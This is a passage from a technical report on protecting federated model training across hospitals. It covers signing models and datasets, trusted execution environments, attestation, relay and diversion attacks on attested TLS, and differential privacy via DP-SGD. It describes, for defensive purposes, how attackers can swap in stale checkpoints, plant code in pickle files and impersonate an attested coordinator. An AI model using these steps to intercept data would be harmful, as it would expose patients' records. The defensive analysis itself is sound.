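| Dependencies | Their publishers, if they sign at all | During installation, along with exact hashes |
| Dataset | The organization that prepared it | As each machine loads it |
| Configuration | The person who approves the run | Before training starts |
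| Checkpoint | The training job, as it saves the files | Before every restart |
| Final model | The training job, then the publisher | Before each use |

CoSAI advises signing as early as possible and checking as late as possible. If the publisher signs the model only on release day, an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and signing, and the signature would cover the altered version. Checking late leaves less time in which someone can change a file between the check and its use.

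Signature tools are most mature for container images. Kubernetes, the standard software for running containers on a cluster, can refuse to start an image that lacks an approved signature, but this check often misses models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) explains that the usual setup downloads the model after Kubernetes has approved the container, so no earlier check can cover the model's contents. It proposes checking the model in the program that downloads it.

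Datasets pose a different problem because training reads the records in random order, while an ordinary hash depends on the order. Gan and Ghodsi hash each record separately and add up the results. If three records have the hashes 12, 7 and 30, the total is 49 in any order. Their system keeps a running total for each data provider and compares it with the provider's signed total at the end. This adds little work, but it detects a tampered record only after the model has trained on it.

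A valid signature doesn't show that a checkpoint is the latest one. A signature from March is still valid in June, so an attacker with access to the disk could replace the latest checkpoint with an older one and undo months of training. The restart procedure should also check that the checkpoint's hash matches the expected hash in a record that the attacker can't edit.

### Files that run code when they load

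Python's pickle format, which PyTorch has long used for checkpoints, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Those instructions can call other functions on the machine, so a malicious checkpoint can run code when someone loads it.

A signature shows that the file is the one the signer approved, but it doesn't remove any of this code. The signer may have been malicious, or may have built on someone else's file without inspecting it. CoSAI treats a ban on pickle files as a separate rule that an organization can enforce alongside its signature checks.

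The safer choice is a format such as safetensors, which stores only numbers and a description of their layout. PyTorch also has a restricted loader for pickle files, the default since version 2.6. It isn't a perfect substitute, because a flaw in earlier versions let malicious files run code even with the restriction on.

A program also needs to check a pickle file's signature before loading the file, because loading it runs any code it contains. Gan and Ghodsi's method hashes a model after it reaches GPU memory, so it suits formats that contain only numbers.

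### How long signing takes

Nearly all the time spent signing a model goes into hashing it, because the program has to read the whole model. In Gan and Ghodsi's tests, the signature itself took about 9 milliseconds. Hashing a model with 1.6 billion weights took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function, and a GPU was up to 269 times faster.

Sigstore's developers timed an early version of the signing software on a 14 GB model with 7 billion weights. On a machine with 48 virtual processors, signing took 12.2 seconds when the program hashed files one after another and 2.1 seconds when it hashed pieces in parallel. On a machine with two virtual processors, both methods took about two minutes. Each figure comes from a single run.

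At these rates, signing the 95 GB checkpoint that Maurya and colleagues measured for a model of similar size would take about 14 seconds on the larger machine and 14 minutes on the smaller one, if the disks can supply data that fast. The Upstage cluster usually went more than two hours between checkpoints, so signing would take only a small share of that time on a well-equipped machine.

Kliukovkin tested models of 2 to 140 GB and found that hashing the data as it downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while reading the model again afterward to hash it added up to 53%.

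### Who signs and who checks

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face, which hosts machine learning models, had the lowest share of signed files of the four registries studied, and that 76.1% of its signatures were invalid. The researchers couldn't determine why the signatures were invalid because Hugging Face didn't publish the signers' public keys.

NVIDIA began signing all the models it publishes in its own catalog in March 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced version 1.0 of the signing software on April 4. The Coalition for Secure AI approved its guidance on September 29. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore with its own login provider, but still labels the feature experimental.

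OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, in which the site automatically signed each model with the uploader's identity. This makes signing almost effortless. Although a signature made at upload identifies the uploader, it can't show that the model is the one that came out of training.

Signature checking has spread more slowly than signing. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that users still had to check signatures manually when they downloaded models for serving, and his automatic check for KServe, a widely used serving platform, was still a proposal. A signature that nobody checks gives no protection, so a federation should make its software reject unsigned files instead of relying on staff to run a command.

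### Poisoned models and stolen keys

A developer can unknowingly train a model on poisoned data and sign it in good faith, and every signature check will still pass. CoSAI says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and relies on accountability instead. Signed claims identify who vouched for a bad model, and provenance records help investigators find the data responsible and any other models trained on it. These records help once someone discovers the problem, but they do little to reveal a hidden backdoor, because a model can score well on ordinary tests and misbehave only on inputs that the attacker chose.

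Stolen keys are a more direct threat. *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk*, from the security company Aikido, describes a theft of credentials that could let an attacker sign and publish software as HashiCorp, a major supplier of cloud management tools. Nobody had found a malicious release when Aikido published its account. Short-lived keys and hardware tokens make such thefts harder, and a public log makes misuse easier to notice.

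None of these measures helps if an attacker corrupts the process before signing. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders altered the company's build system, and the company then signed the tampered software. A federation can reduce this risk by requiring a second signature from a separate system that repeats the build. Repeating the build is practical for a container image but rarely for a trained model.

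Signatures reduce the set of possible attackers from everyone who can modify a file to those who can influence its signer. They don't protect the file's contents once a machine has loaded them. An administrator who controls the machine can alter the weights in memory after a successful check, or replace the program that performs the check. Guarding against either attack requires a trusted execution environment.

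## What trusted execution environments guarantee, and how attestation can fail

On an ordinary server, the operating system can read and change the memory of every program. In a cloud, the hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, can do the same. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts the protected memory and blocks outside access to it, even by the operating system or hypervisor.

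### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, protect an enclave, which is part of a single program. The processor encrypts the enclave's data on its way to main memory and decrypts it on the way back, using a key that no software can read. The enclave still needs the untrusted operating system to reach the disk and the network, so developers have to split their program in two or add a library that stands in for the operating system.

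The first SGX processors reserved only 128 MB for all the enclaves on a machine, half the size of the gradient in Avesani and colleagues' example. Later server processors allow hundreds of gigabytes, but to make this possible Intel removed a safeguard that detected old encrypted data put back into memory. Enclaves are now big enough for a coordinator that sums updates, but they are poorly suited to training on GPUs because NVIDIA's confidential GPUs work with confidential virtual machines instead.

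A confidential virtual machine (VM) protects everything inside it, including the operating system, so most training software runs unchanged. But there is more code to trust, and a flaw in the VM's operating system, a driver or PyTorch can expose data that a small enclave would have kept separate.

The two main versions are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, and both give each VM its own memory encryption key. With TDX, a small program signed by Intel, the TDX module, runs between the hypervisor and the VM. With SEV-SNP, a separate security processor on the chip manages the keys, and the main processor checks a table of which VM owns each page of memory so the hypervisor can't swap one page for another.

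Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, trace each key to the part of the machine that holds it:

| Key | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Memory encryption key | Processor hardware and firmware | Processor hardware and firmware |
| Key that signs attestations | A special Intel enclave | The security processor's firmware |
| Private key for TLS connections | Ordinary software inside the VM | Ordinary software inside the VM |

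The cloud operator should have none of these keys. The TLS key has the weakest protection because the VM's own software creates it, and a bug in that software can leak it.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a replay attack, which puts old encrypted data back into memory, on TDX, SEV-SNP and the newer version of SGX. The attacker needs control of the server and a device fitted between the processor and its memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) therefore goes too far in stating that the hardware detects tampering with a VM's memory, including replay.

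The operator also controls the machine's resources and can pause the VM or switch it off, so a TEE doesn't guarantee that training will finish. The operator can see how much memory the VM has, when it is busy, which disk blocks it uses, and when and how much data it sends. Researchers have also extracted secrets from subtler patterns, known as side channels.

Anything the VM writes to disk or sends over a network leaves the protected memory, so the software inside the VM has to encrypt checkpoints and updates first, with keys that the operator doesn't hold.

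### Confidential GPUs

Training usually needs GPUs, whose memory is outside the CPU's protection. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends that protection to the GPUs. The GPU starts in a restricted state, and the driver inside the VM sets up an encrypted session with it before sending any data.

The GPU can't read the VM's private memory directly, so the driver encrypts each block of data and places it in a buffer in ordinary memory, where the operator can read only ciphertext. The GPU copies the block and decrypts it. Results return the same way, and the commands that start each calculation are also encrypted.

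Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, checked part of this on a server with eight Blackwell GPUs. They copied 8.25 GiB of data from a GPU to the VM and recorded 17,505 calls to the decryption software, covering 8.44 GiB. This is good evidence that the encryption runs on all the data, but it doesn't show that an attacker couldn't get around it. Asad and Grunseid say they didn't audit any security property.

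They also describe data as encrypted in GPU memory, but they didn't test this. On the earlier Hopper generation, NVIDIA leaves GPU memory unencrypted. It relies on hardware that blocks outside access and on memory chips that are hard to tap because they sit in the same package as the GPU. Both designs shut out a remote administrator, but the difference matters against someone with physical access and laboratory equipment.

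In confidential mode, NVIDIA also restricts precise GPU timers, because their readings could reveal something about the data, and turns off detailed profiling. A team diagnosing a slow training run may have to reproduce the problem outside the TEE with data that isn't sensitive.

The protection also covers NVLink traffic between Blackwell GPUs. Asad and Grunseid ran their server with NVLink encryption on and found that confidential mode blocks one feature, which sends the same data to many GPUs at once through the NVLink switch. Programs that rely on this feature need another method.

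The protection does not extend beyond a single server. Asad and Grunseid did not test traffic between servers, and they expect it to be harder to handle in confidential mode. A training job that spans several servers therefore needs separate encryption for the gradients it sends between them.

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, announced in January 2026, is meant to extend the protected area to a whole rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale system with confidential computing across the processors, the GPUs and NVLink. If this works, a job with 72 GPUs could stay inside one protected area. But this is a manufacturer's claim about a new design, and Asad and Grunseid's results don't carry over to that design because they come from a different processor and an older GPU. The 504 GPUs in Lablup's cluster would fill seven such racks, and traffic between racks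 would still need its own encryption.

### Attestation, step by step

A hospital needs attestation to check whether a cloud machine is a TEE and what software it runs. Suppose the hospitals' coordinator runs in a confidential VM at a cloud provider, and hospital A encrypts its updates with its own key. Hospital A wants to give the VM that key only if the VM runs the agreed software.

The hardware first measures the software it loads by hashing it. Later startup stages hash each further component before running it and mix the result into a running total. In a toy version, the machine multiplies the total by 10, adds the component's hash and keeps the remainder after division by 97. If the firmware has the hash 4, the operating system 7 and the aggregation program 2, the total goes from 0 to 4, then 47, then 84. If altering the program changes its hash to 3, the total ends at 85. Loading the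 firmware and operating system in the wrong order gives 63. Real TEEs use cryptographic hashes, so an attacker can't feasibly find a malicious program that gives the same total as the original.

The VM then requests a signed report, which can include a short piece of data from the VM. Here, the VM includes a random number that the hospital has just sent and a public key that the VM has just created. On an AMD machine, the security processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets in that chip and from its firmware version. On an Intel machine, a special enclave signs it. Certificates link the signing key to the manufacturer. The GPU issues a separate report, and the hospital should check both.

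The hospital's software then verifies the signature and its link to Intel or AMD, and confirms that the random number is the one it sent, which rules out an old report. It also checks that the firmware is up to date, debugging is off, and the measurement equals 84.

The hospital needs a trustworthy source for the number 84. It can build the software from source code and calculate the measurement itself, or accept a value signed by someone it trusts. Attestation therefore depends on signed artifacts and a repeatable build. Without them, the hospital learns that the VM runs software with measurement 84 but not what that software does.

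If everything matches, the hospital encrypts its key with the public key from the report and sends it. Only the VM has the matching private key, so nothing else can decrypt the message. If the measurement is 85, the hospital sends nothing and the VM can't decrypt the updates. A company can also protect a model this way, by storing the weights encrypted and releasing their key only to a VM that passes attestation. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026) describes this pattern, in which a VM starts without any secrets and fetches them after it passes attestation.

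Each hospital can run the check itself or use an outside verification service. A service is easier, but the hospitals then have to trust its answers. Mihalcea points out that the service's owner can also see who connects to whom and when.

Attestation is quick compared with a training round. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) reports measurements by Markus Rudy, who works on the confidential computing system Contrast. Setting up a connection and producing a report took a median of 140 milliseconds on AMD hardware and about a second on Intel hardware. Checking the Intel report took another 340 milliseconds.

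### What a valid attestation leaves open

A matching measurement shows that the VM loaded the expected software. If that software has a bug, every copy has the same bug and the same correct measurement. An attacker who sends the coordinator a malicious file that exploits the bug could take over a VM that has just passed attestation.

Nor does attestation limit what the approved program releases, which could be an exact sum that lets two hospitals recover the third's update.

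Attestation describes the machine only at the moment of signing. A training run can last for weeks, and an attacker could take over the software a minute after the check. Mihalcea recommends repeating the attestation during long connections, which shortens the time an attacker has but can't eliminate it. The startup measurement also omits anything the VM loads later, such as a checkpoint, so the program has to check the checkpoint's signature itself. The hospital can rely on that check because the measurement covers the program's code.

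The public key in the report can be weak as well. AMD's firmware copies whatever data the VM supplies into the report without interpreting it, so a valid report doesn't show that the VM generated its key properly or that nobody else has a copy. Sardar and colleagues give the example of CVE-2025-62626, a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors where some random-number instructions could report success while returning values that weren't random enough. Nobody has shown that this flaw broke a particular attestation system, but an attacker might be able to guess a key that a VM generated from such values.

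Mistakes in the checking software can lead a client to trust a system it should reject, even when the hardware works correctly. In August 2026, the developers of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, disclosed that their software could accept an AMD attestation report whose added data was empty or missing. The same month, Edgeless Systems disclosed that the policies its Contrast software generated didn't catch every substituted container image.

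The signature on an attestation report can be trusted only if the signing key stays secret. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes Mior, a November 2026 attack that lets a malicious operator forge SEV-SNP attestation reports. A client cannot detect the forgery from the report alone.

### Tying the report to a connection

A hospital that sends an update needs to know whose machine is at the other end of the connection and what software it runs. Attested TLS is meant to show both, but it has proved hard to get right because an attacker can try to present a genuine attestation report from one machine on a connection to a different machine.

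Designs differ in when the TEE signs its report. Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, lists the attacks known for each:

| When the TEE signs | Main advantage | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the TLS handshake | TLS stays unchanged, and many connections can reuse one report | Replay of an old report, diversion |
| During the handshake | The report is fresh, and the client has it before the handshake ends | Diversion, relay |
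| After the handshake, before any data | The TEE can tie the report to the finished connection and repeat it later | None |

Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, and several groups of co-authors found the diversion and relay attacks with ProVerif, a program that analyzes security protocols. The user describes the protocol's messages, the attacker's powers and the property that should hold, and ProVerif searches for a sequence of messages that violates that property. ProVerif assumes the cryptography itself is perfect, as does the software used to find the early flaws in TLS 1.3's client authentication.

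### The diversion attack

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two attested TLS protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft proposed to the IETF. In both, the server sends its attestation report instead of a normal certificate, so the client can check that it has reached a genuine TEE running the right software, but not whose TEE it is.

An attacker who has extracted the signing key from any one machine in the world can redirect the hospital's connection to that machine and use the key to sign a report with the expected measurement. The hospital then accepts the report and sends its update to the attacker. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) describes this attack, which requires control of the network and one such key. Researchers have obtained keys of this kind through physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

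One remedy is to keep the ordinary certificate and add attestation to it, so that an attacker would need the coordinator's private key as well as an attestation key. Mihalcea also asks for the attestation report to include an identifier for the specific machine. That helps only if the client knows which identifiers are legitimate, so the hospitals would have to get a list from the cloud provider and update it as the provider replaces machines.

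### The relay attack

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet then assumed that a protocol had already fixed the diversion problem, and looked for a different attack on designs that sign during the handshake. In this attack, the attestation report is genuine and the attacker doesn't need an attestation key.

Suppose the coordinator's VM puts two things in its report, the hospital's random number and the VM's public key for TLS. An attacker who has obtained the matching private key can proceed as follows:

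1. The hospital tries to connect to the coordinator, but the attacker intercepts the connection and receives the hospital's random number.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the real VM and passes on the same number.
3. The VM returns a genuine report that contains the number and its public key.
4. The attacker forwards the report to the hospital and signs the hospital's handshake with the stolen private key.
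5. The hospital finds the right software, the right number and the right key, and sends its update to the attacker.

Without the private key, the attacker fails at the fourth step because the signature must match the public key in the report. In some designs, however, the report contains only a random number, so anyone who can reach a genuine TEE can pass on its report. Sardar places an earlier version of Meta's AI system in this group, although the security company Trail of Bits had reviewed it extensively. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a separate paper on physical attacks, also distinguishes these weaker designs from those that fail only if a private key leaks.

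The group tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection: the random number from the client's first TLS message, a separate random number for attestation, the server's public key, a value calculated from the client's first message, and three combinations of these. ProVerif found a relay attack on all seven.

TLS uses a record of the handshake, up to the server's Finished message, to calculate the keys that protect application data. That record includes the attestation report, which is sent in an earlier message. To tie the report to those keys, the TEE would have to put a value into the report that depends on the report itself. According to Sardar, a report signed during the handshake can be tied at best to the temporary keys that protect the handshake, which come into use before the client has authenticated the server.

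A report signed after the connection is set up can include a value that both ends calculate from that connection. Suppose the hospital's connection to the attacker gives the value 5c1a… and the attacker's connection to the VM gives e08f…. The real VM will sign only e08f…, the value from its own connection. The hospital expects 5c1a…, so it rejects the report, even if the attacker has the VM's TLS key. This works only if the hospital sends no data until it has checked the report.

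The formal models cover only connections in which the server alone authenticates, so a federation that uses mutual TLS is outside the analysis. Client certificates would stop an outsider from posing as a hospital, but they wouldn't by themselves stop an attacker from posing as the coordinator.

### CVE-2026-33697 and the affected systems

The relay attack is cataloged as CVE-2026-33697, published on March 26, 2026. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both Intel and AMD hardware. No patch existed at the time. According to the entry, an attacker must first extract the TLS private key through physical access to the server, a side channel, or an attack that exploits how processors run instructions ahead of time. The entry suggests mutual attested TLS with certificates from a certificate authority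 as one way to reduce, but not eliminate, the risk.

The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues note that Heartbleed has the same score, and that the physical attacks on TEEs score lower or have no score. They conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing, but the scores only weakly support that ranking. Heartbleed worked over the internet against any vulnerable server, while OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the relay attack as complex and requiring local access. If a system ties its reports to a TLS key, the attacker may first need to carry out one of the lower-scoring attacks.

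The flaw makes another breach worse. An attacker who can read memory inside a TEE might steal some of the hospitals' data directly. With the relay attack, stealing one small key is enough to impersonate the coordinator and receive everything the hospitals send for as long as clients accept that key.

Several other systems use the same kind of design. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) names Contrast and Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, had a demonstration version, which its developers archived on July 22. Privasys, another maker of confidential computing software, published a series of advisories in early September and changed two of its libraries to perform attestation after the handshake.

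In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered both Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. Contrast seems to have dealt with the problem soon afterward, since OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) lists only versions before 1.16.0 as affected. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) describes another problem at Privasys, a critical flaw from October in how its VM software checks where a message or connection comes from.

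Sardar and colleagues count 14 published entries about attestation during the handshake, but there are fewer separate flaws, because three entries record the original Cocos AI problem in different catalogs. Some of the others describe ordinary mistakes in checking reports or container images, which could also occur in a system that attests after the handshake.

### Is the hardware at fault?

*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) accepts the findings but argues that they concern one way of building a protocol. It disputes press coverage suggesting that the central trust mechanism of confidential computing was broken. The TEE still isolates its memory and its report is still genuine, but the protocol doesn't connect that report to the channel carrying the data. Steve Van Lare has a commercial interest as an engineering executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software,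 but the argument is sound for the relay attack, and Sardar's analysis also assumes that the hardware works.

Van Lare recommends attesting each TEE before any connection exists, giving a shared secret only to those that pass, and using that secret to set up the connections. A machine that relays a real TEE's report cannot read the secret if the sender encrypts it to a key that only that TEE has.

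Diversion is still possible with this method, although he claims otherwise. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can forge a valid report and receive the secret like any other machine, so the method removes the timing problem but still requires a check of whose machine is requesting the secret. It also relies on the secret staying inside the TEE, and an attacker who can extract a TLS private key from memory might extract the shared secret too.

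Two research groups propose other repairs. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, have the TEE attest to the server's temporary key share, which is different for each connection, and hold back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. Their system needs no changes to the application or the TLS library. *TEE Anchor* adds proof that the machine belongs to an organization whose premises an attacker can't easily enter. This addresses physical attacks as well as relays, but it requires some of the trust in the cloud provider that TEEs are supposed to make unnecessary.

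### The state of the IETF's work

The IETF has a working group for attested TLS, called SEAT. The charter in *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* requires the group to produce a standard that ties attestation to a TLS 1.3 connection without changing TLS's existing messages or key derivation. It also requires the group to work with researchers on formal analysis.

It has adopted Mihalcea's document on goals and use cases, which calls for a cryptographic tie to the specific connection and cites CVE-2026-33697 as the reason. It hasn't chosen a protocol. The competing proposals are individual submissions, as are Sardar's Internet-Drafts, including the one that calls attestation during the handshake harmful. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it carries no endorsement from the IETF.

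Supporters of attestation during the handshake withdrew one vulnerable draft in July 2026 but continue to develop another. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues argue in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (2026) that handling everything inside TLS is safer than relying on each application's developers to do the check correctly. Their August version ties the report to the handshake messages, to which both ends contribute fresh random values, and to a TLS key that stays inside the TEE. They recommend using it alongside ordinary certificates and acknowledge that it still needs formal validation. Sardar and colleagues object that the value in the report includes no secret shared by the two ends, and so doesn't prevent relays.

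In the rival proposal, attestation happens after the handshake, through an existing TLS feature that lets either end prove more about itself on an open connection. When supporters asked the working group about adopting the proposal in November 2025, 10 participants had read the draft and 16 hadn't, according to a poll recorded in IETF's *SEAT*. Sardar lists Google and Microsoft among those already using attestation after the handshake.

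For a federation that has to choose now, attesting after the handshake and keeping mutual TLS certificates looks like the better option. It lets the hospitals repeat attestation during a long training run. No one has published an attack on it, but in July 2026 Sardar described the formal proof of its security as still in progress, so the case for it rests partly on the absence of a known flaw.

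## What differential privacy guarantees, and the proof behind it

A coordinator can pass every attestation check and still publish a model that reveals something about one patient. Differential privacy (DP), first defined in 2006, limits such leaks.

### The definition

Suppose two datasets, *D* and *D*′, are identical except that one contains a patient record that the other lacks. *M* is a randomized procedure, such as a whole training run, and *S* is any set of results it could produce, such as all the models that classify a certain scan as cancer. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call *M* (ε, δ)-differentially private if every such pair of datasets and every *S* satisfy

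Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Here Pr means probability and *e* is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely one record can make any result. The formula also holds with the two datasets swapped, so ε also limits how much less likely one record can make it.

Delta (δ) is a small allowance for results that break the epsilon limit. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft guide for NIST, show why it must be tiny. A program that picks one of *n* patients at random and publishes that patient's full record satisfies the definition if delta is above 1/*n*. The three hospitals in the earlier example hold 400 records, so their delta should be far below 0.0025. A common choice is 0.00001.

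### What epsilon means for an attacker's odds

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain patient's record was in the training data. Apart from the rare results that delta covers, seeing the released model can raise the attacker's odds that the record was included by a factor of at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>. That factor is about 2.7 for an epsilon of 1 and 2,981 for an epsilon of 8.

| Attacker's belief before seeing the model | Highest belief afterward, ε = 1 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 8 |
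|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 11% | 97% |
| 50% | 73% | 92% | 99.97% |

At an epsilon of 1, an attacker whose initial guess about a record was no better than chance still has a good chance of being wrong. At an epsilon of 8, the proof doesn't rule out the attacker becoming nearly certain. These upper bounds apply to the worst-case record, even if the attacker controls all the others. Real attacks may be much less accurate, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

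Near and Darais report a consensus that an epsilon of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many deployments have used values up to 20, but experiments have shown that values near 20 don't always give meaningful privacy.

### DP-SGD, line by line

Abadi and colleagues reject adding noise to the final weights of a normally trained model because nobody has a useful limit on how much one record can change those weights. Without that limit, the noise needed to be safe would be so large that it would ruin the model.

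Their method, DP-SGD, adds noise during training instead. It modifies stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is ordinary training on random groups of examples. Each step has five lines:

1. Choose records. The program includes each of the *N* records independently with probability *q*, so a step uses about *L* = *qN* records.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each chosen record: *g*<sub>i</sub> = ∇ℓ(*w*; *x*<sub>i</sub>), where *w* is the current weights, *x*<sub>i</sub> is the record and ℓ is the model's error on it.
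3. Clip each gradient to length *C*: *ḡ*<sub>i</sub> = *g*<sub>i</sub> / max(1, ‖*g*<sub>i</sub>‖ / *C*). The length ‖*g*<sub>i</sub>‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Shorter gradients stay as they are.
4. Sum the clipped gradients, add noise and divide: *g̃* = (Σ *ḡ*<sub>i</sub> + noise) / *L*. For each weight, the program draws a random number from a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with a standard deviation of σ*C*.
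5. Update the weights: *w*<sub>new</sub> = *w* − η*g̃*, where η is the learning rate.

Suppose the three gradients from the first example, (2, −1), (4, 3) and (0, 1), belong to three records, with *C* at 2.5 and σ at 1. Their lengths are about 2.2, 5 and 1. Only the second exceeds *C*, and clipping halves it to (2, 1.5). The sum is then (4, 1.5) instead of (6, 3). If the random draws are 1.1 and −0.6, the noisy sum is (5.1, 0.9) and the average is (1.7, 0.3). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights go from (1, 1) to (0.83, 0.97). Without clipping and noise, they went to (0.8, 0.9).

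The noise is large here because there are only three records. The size of the noise added to the sum depends on σ and *C* but not on the number of records, so in an average over 10,000 records, the same noise would have a standard deviation of 0.00025.

Ordinary training often clips gradients too, but usually after averaging them. This limits the size of the step, but one unusual record could still account for most of it. DP-SGD has to clip each record's gradient separately, and *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, identifies computing those gradients as the slowest part of the method.

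### Why clipping and noise are enough

After clipping, adding or removing one record moves the sum by at most *C*. An attacker who knew all the other records could find this one by subtracting them from the exact sum. Once noise is added, the attacker sees a single draw from one of two bell curves, whose centers are at most *C* apart, and has to guess which curve it came from. If σ is 20, each curve's standard deviation is at least 20 times the distance between the centers, so the curves overlap almost completely.

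Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, measures the attacker's evidence as the privacy loss, the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the observed result is with the record than without it. When the noise is Gaussian, the privacy loss is also Gaussian, with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. For one round of DP-SGD that uses every record, ρ is at most 1/(2σ²). When σ is 20, the mean is 0.00125 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so one round typically shifts the attacker's odds by about 5%.

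The proof needs both noise and clipping. Noise gives each dataset a range of possible sums instead of only one. If gradients weren't clipped, one record could have a gradient of length 1,000, and the two bell curves would barely overlap.

Everything after the fourth line uses only the noisy sum. Bun and Steinke (2016) prove in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* that further processing can't increase the privacy loss unless it uses the original data again. The guarantee therefore holds against someone who sees the weights after every round, as well as someone who only queries the finished model.

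### Adding up a hundred rounds

Suppose every record takes part in every round. The privacy losses from the rounds add up, and so do their means, so after *T* rounds

ρ = *T* / (2σ²)

This holds even though each round starts from the previous round's noisy model. Bun and Steinke then convert ρ to epsilon:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With 100 rounds, σ = 20 and δ = 0.00001, ρ is 100/800, or 0.125, and ln(1/δ) is about 11.5. The square root of their product is about 1.2, so epsilon is 0.125 + 2 × 1.2, or about 2.5. Halving σ to 10 makes ρ four times as large, 0.5, and epsilon rises to about 5.3. To run four times as many rounds at the same epsilon, the hospitals would need to double σ.

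A simpler method is to calculate an epsilon for each round and add them. If each round gets a hundredth of the delta, its epsilon is about 0.285, and the total is 28.5. This bound is valid but very loose, because it assumes that the attacker gets unusually lucky in all 100 rounds, when lucky and unlucky rounds mostly cancel out.

The figure of 2.5 is also somewhat too high. Steinke gives an exact formula for Gaussian noise, which yields about 2.0 for the first run and 4.4 for the second. The formula tightens the bound but doesn't make the runs more private.

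Epsilon describes an unusually bad outcome for the patient. In the run with σ = 20, the total privacy loss has a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.5. About five times out of six, even the worst-case record raises the attacker's odds by a factor of less than 1.9, whereas an epsilon of 2.5 allows a factor of 12.

### Random sampling and privacy accountants

Most training runs use a small random sample of records at each step. At a sampling rate of 1%, a given patient's record is left out of 99 of every 100 steps on average, and the attacker doesn't know which ones. Steinke proves that sampling at rate *q* changes a step's epsilon from ε to ln(1 + *q*(*e*<sup>ε</sup> − 1)). Sampling helps much more when the step already has plenty of noise, and so a small epsilon. At a rate of 1%, an epsilon of 1 falls to 0.017, but an epsilon of 8 falls only to 3.4.

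Abadi and colleagues give an example with 10,000 steps, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and a sampling rate of 1%. If every record took part in every step, ρ would be 312.5 and epsilon about 432, which is useless. According to *Lap2* (2026), the privacy loss of each step scales with the square of the sampling rate. As a rough estimate, a rate of 1% divides ρ by 10,000, and the formula gives an epsilon of about 1.2.

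That shortcut isn't a proof. One way to prove the guarantee by hand is to convert each step's noise to an epsilon and delta, apply the sampling formula and then combine the steps. Steinke points out that this method allows for unlikely results twice, once in each step and again for the whole run. In the example, it gives an epsilon of 9.34.

Engineers therefore use an accountant, a program that tracks the privacy loss across the run and converts it to epsilon only at the end. Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant tracks averages of exponentials of the loss, which are easy to add up over many steps. It gives an epsilon of 1.26 for the same run.

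The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes later accountants based on two related definitions, Rényi DP and Gaussian DP. Researchers are still tightening the conversions between such definitions. *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (November 2026) gave the best possible conversion from the ρ used above to Gaussian DP, and showed that converting each round before adding them up gives a better bound than converting the total.

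The program must sample records the way the proof assumes. Abadi and colleagues assume that the program picks each record independently, but note that in practice programs usually shuffle the records and split them into equal groups. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, 2018) provides a method for analyzing several kinds of sampling, each of which needs its own bound. If a team shuffles its data but reports the epsilon for independent sampling, the proof does not apply to its program.

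### Who adds the noise

In a federation, either the coordinator or the participants can add the noise. The table shows the effect on the sum when the required noise has a standard deviation of 50, for example when σ = 20 and *C* = 2.5.

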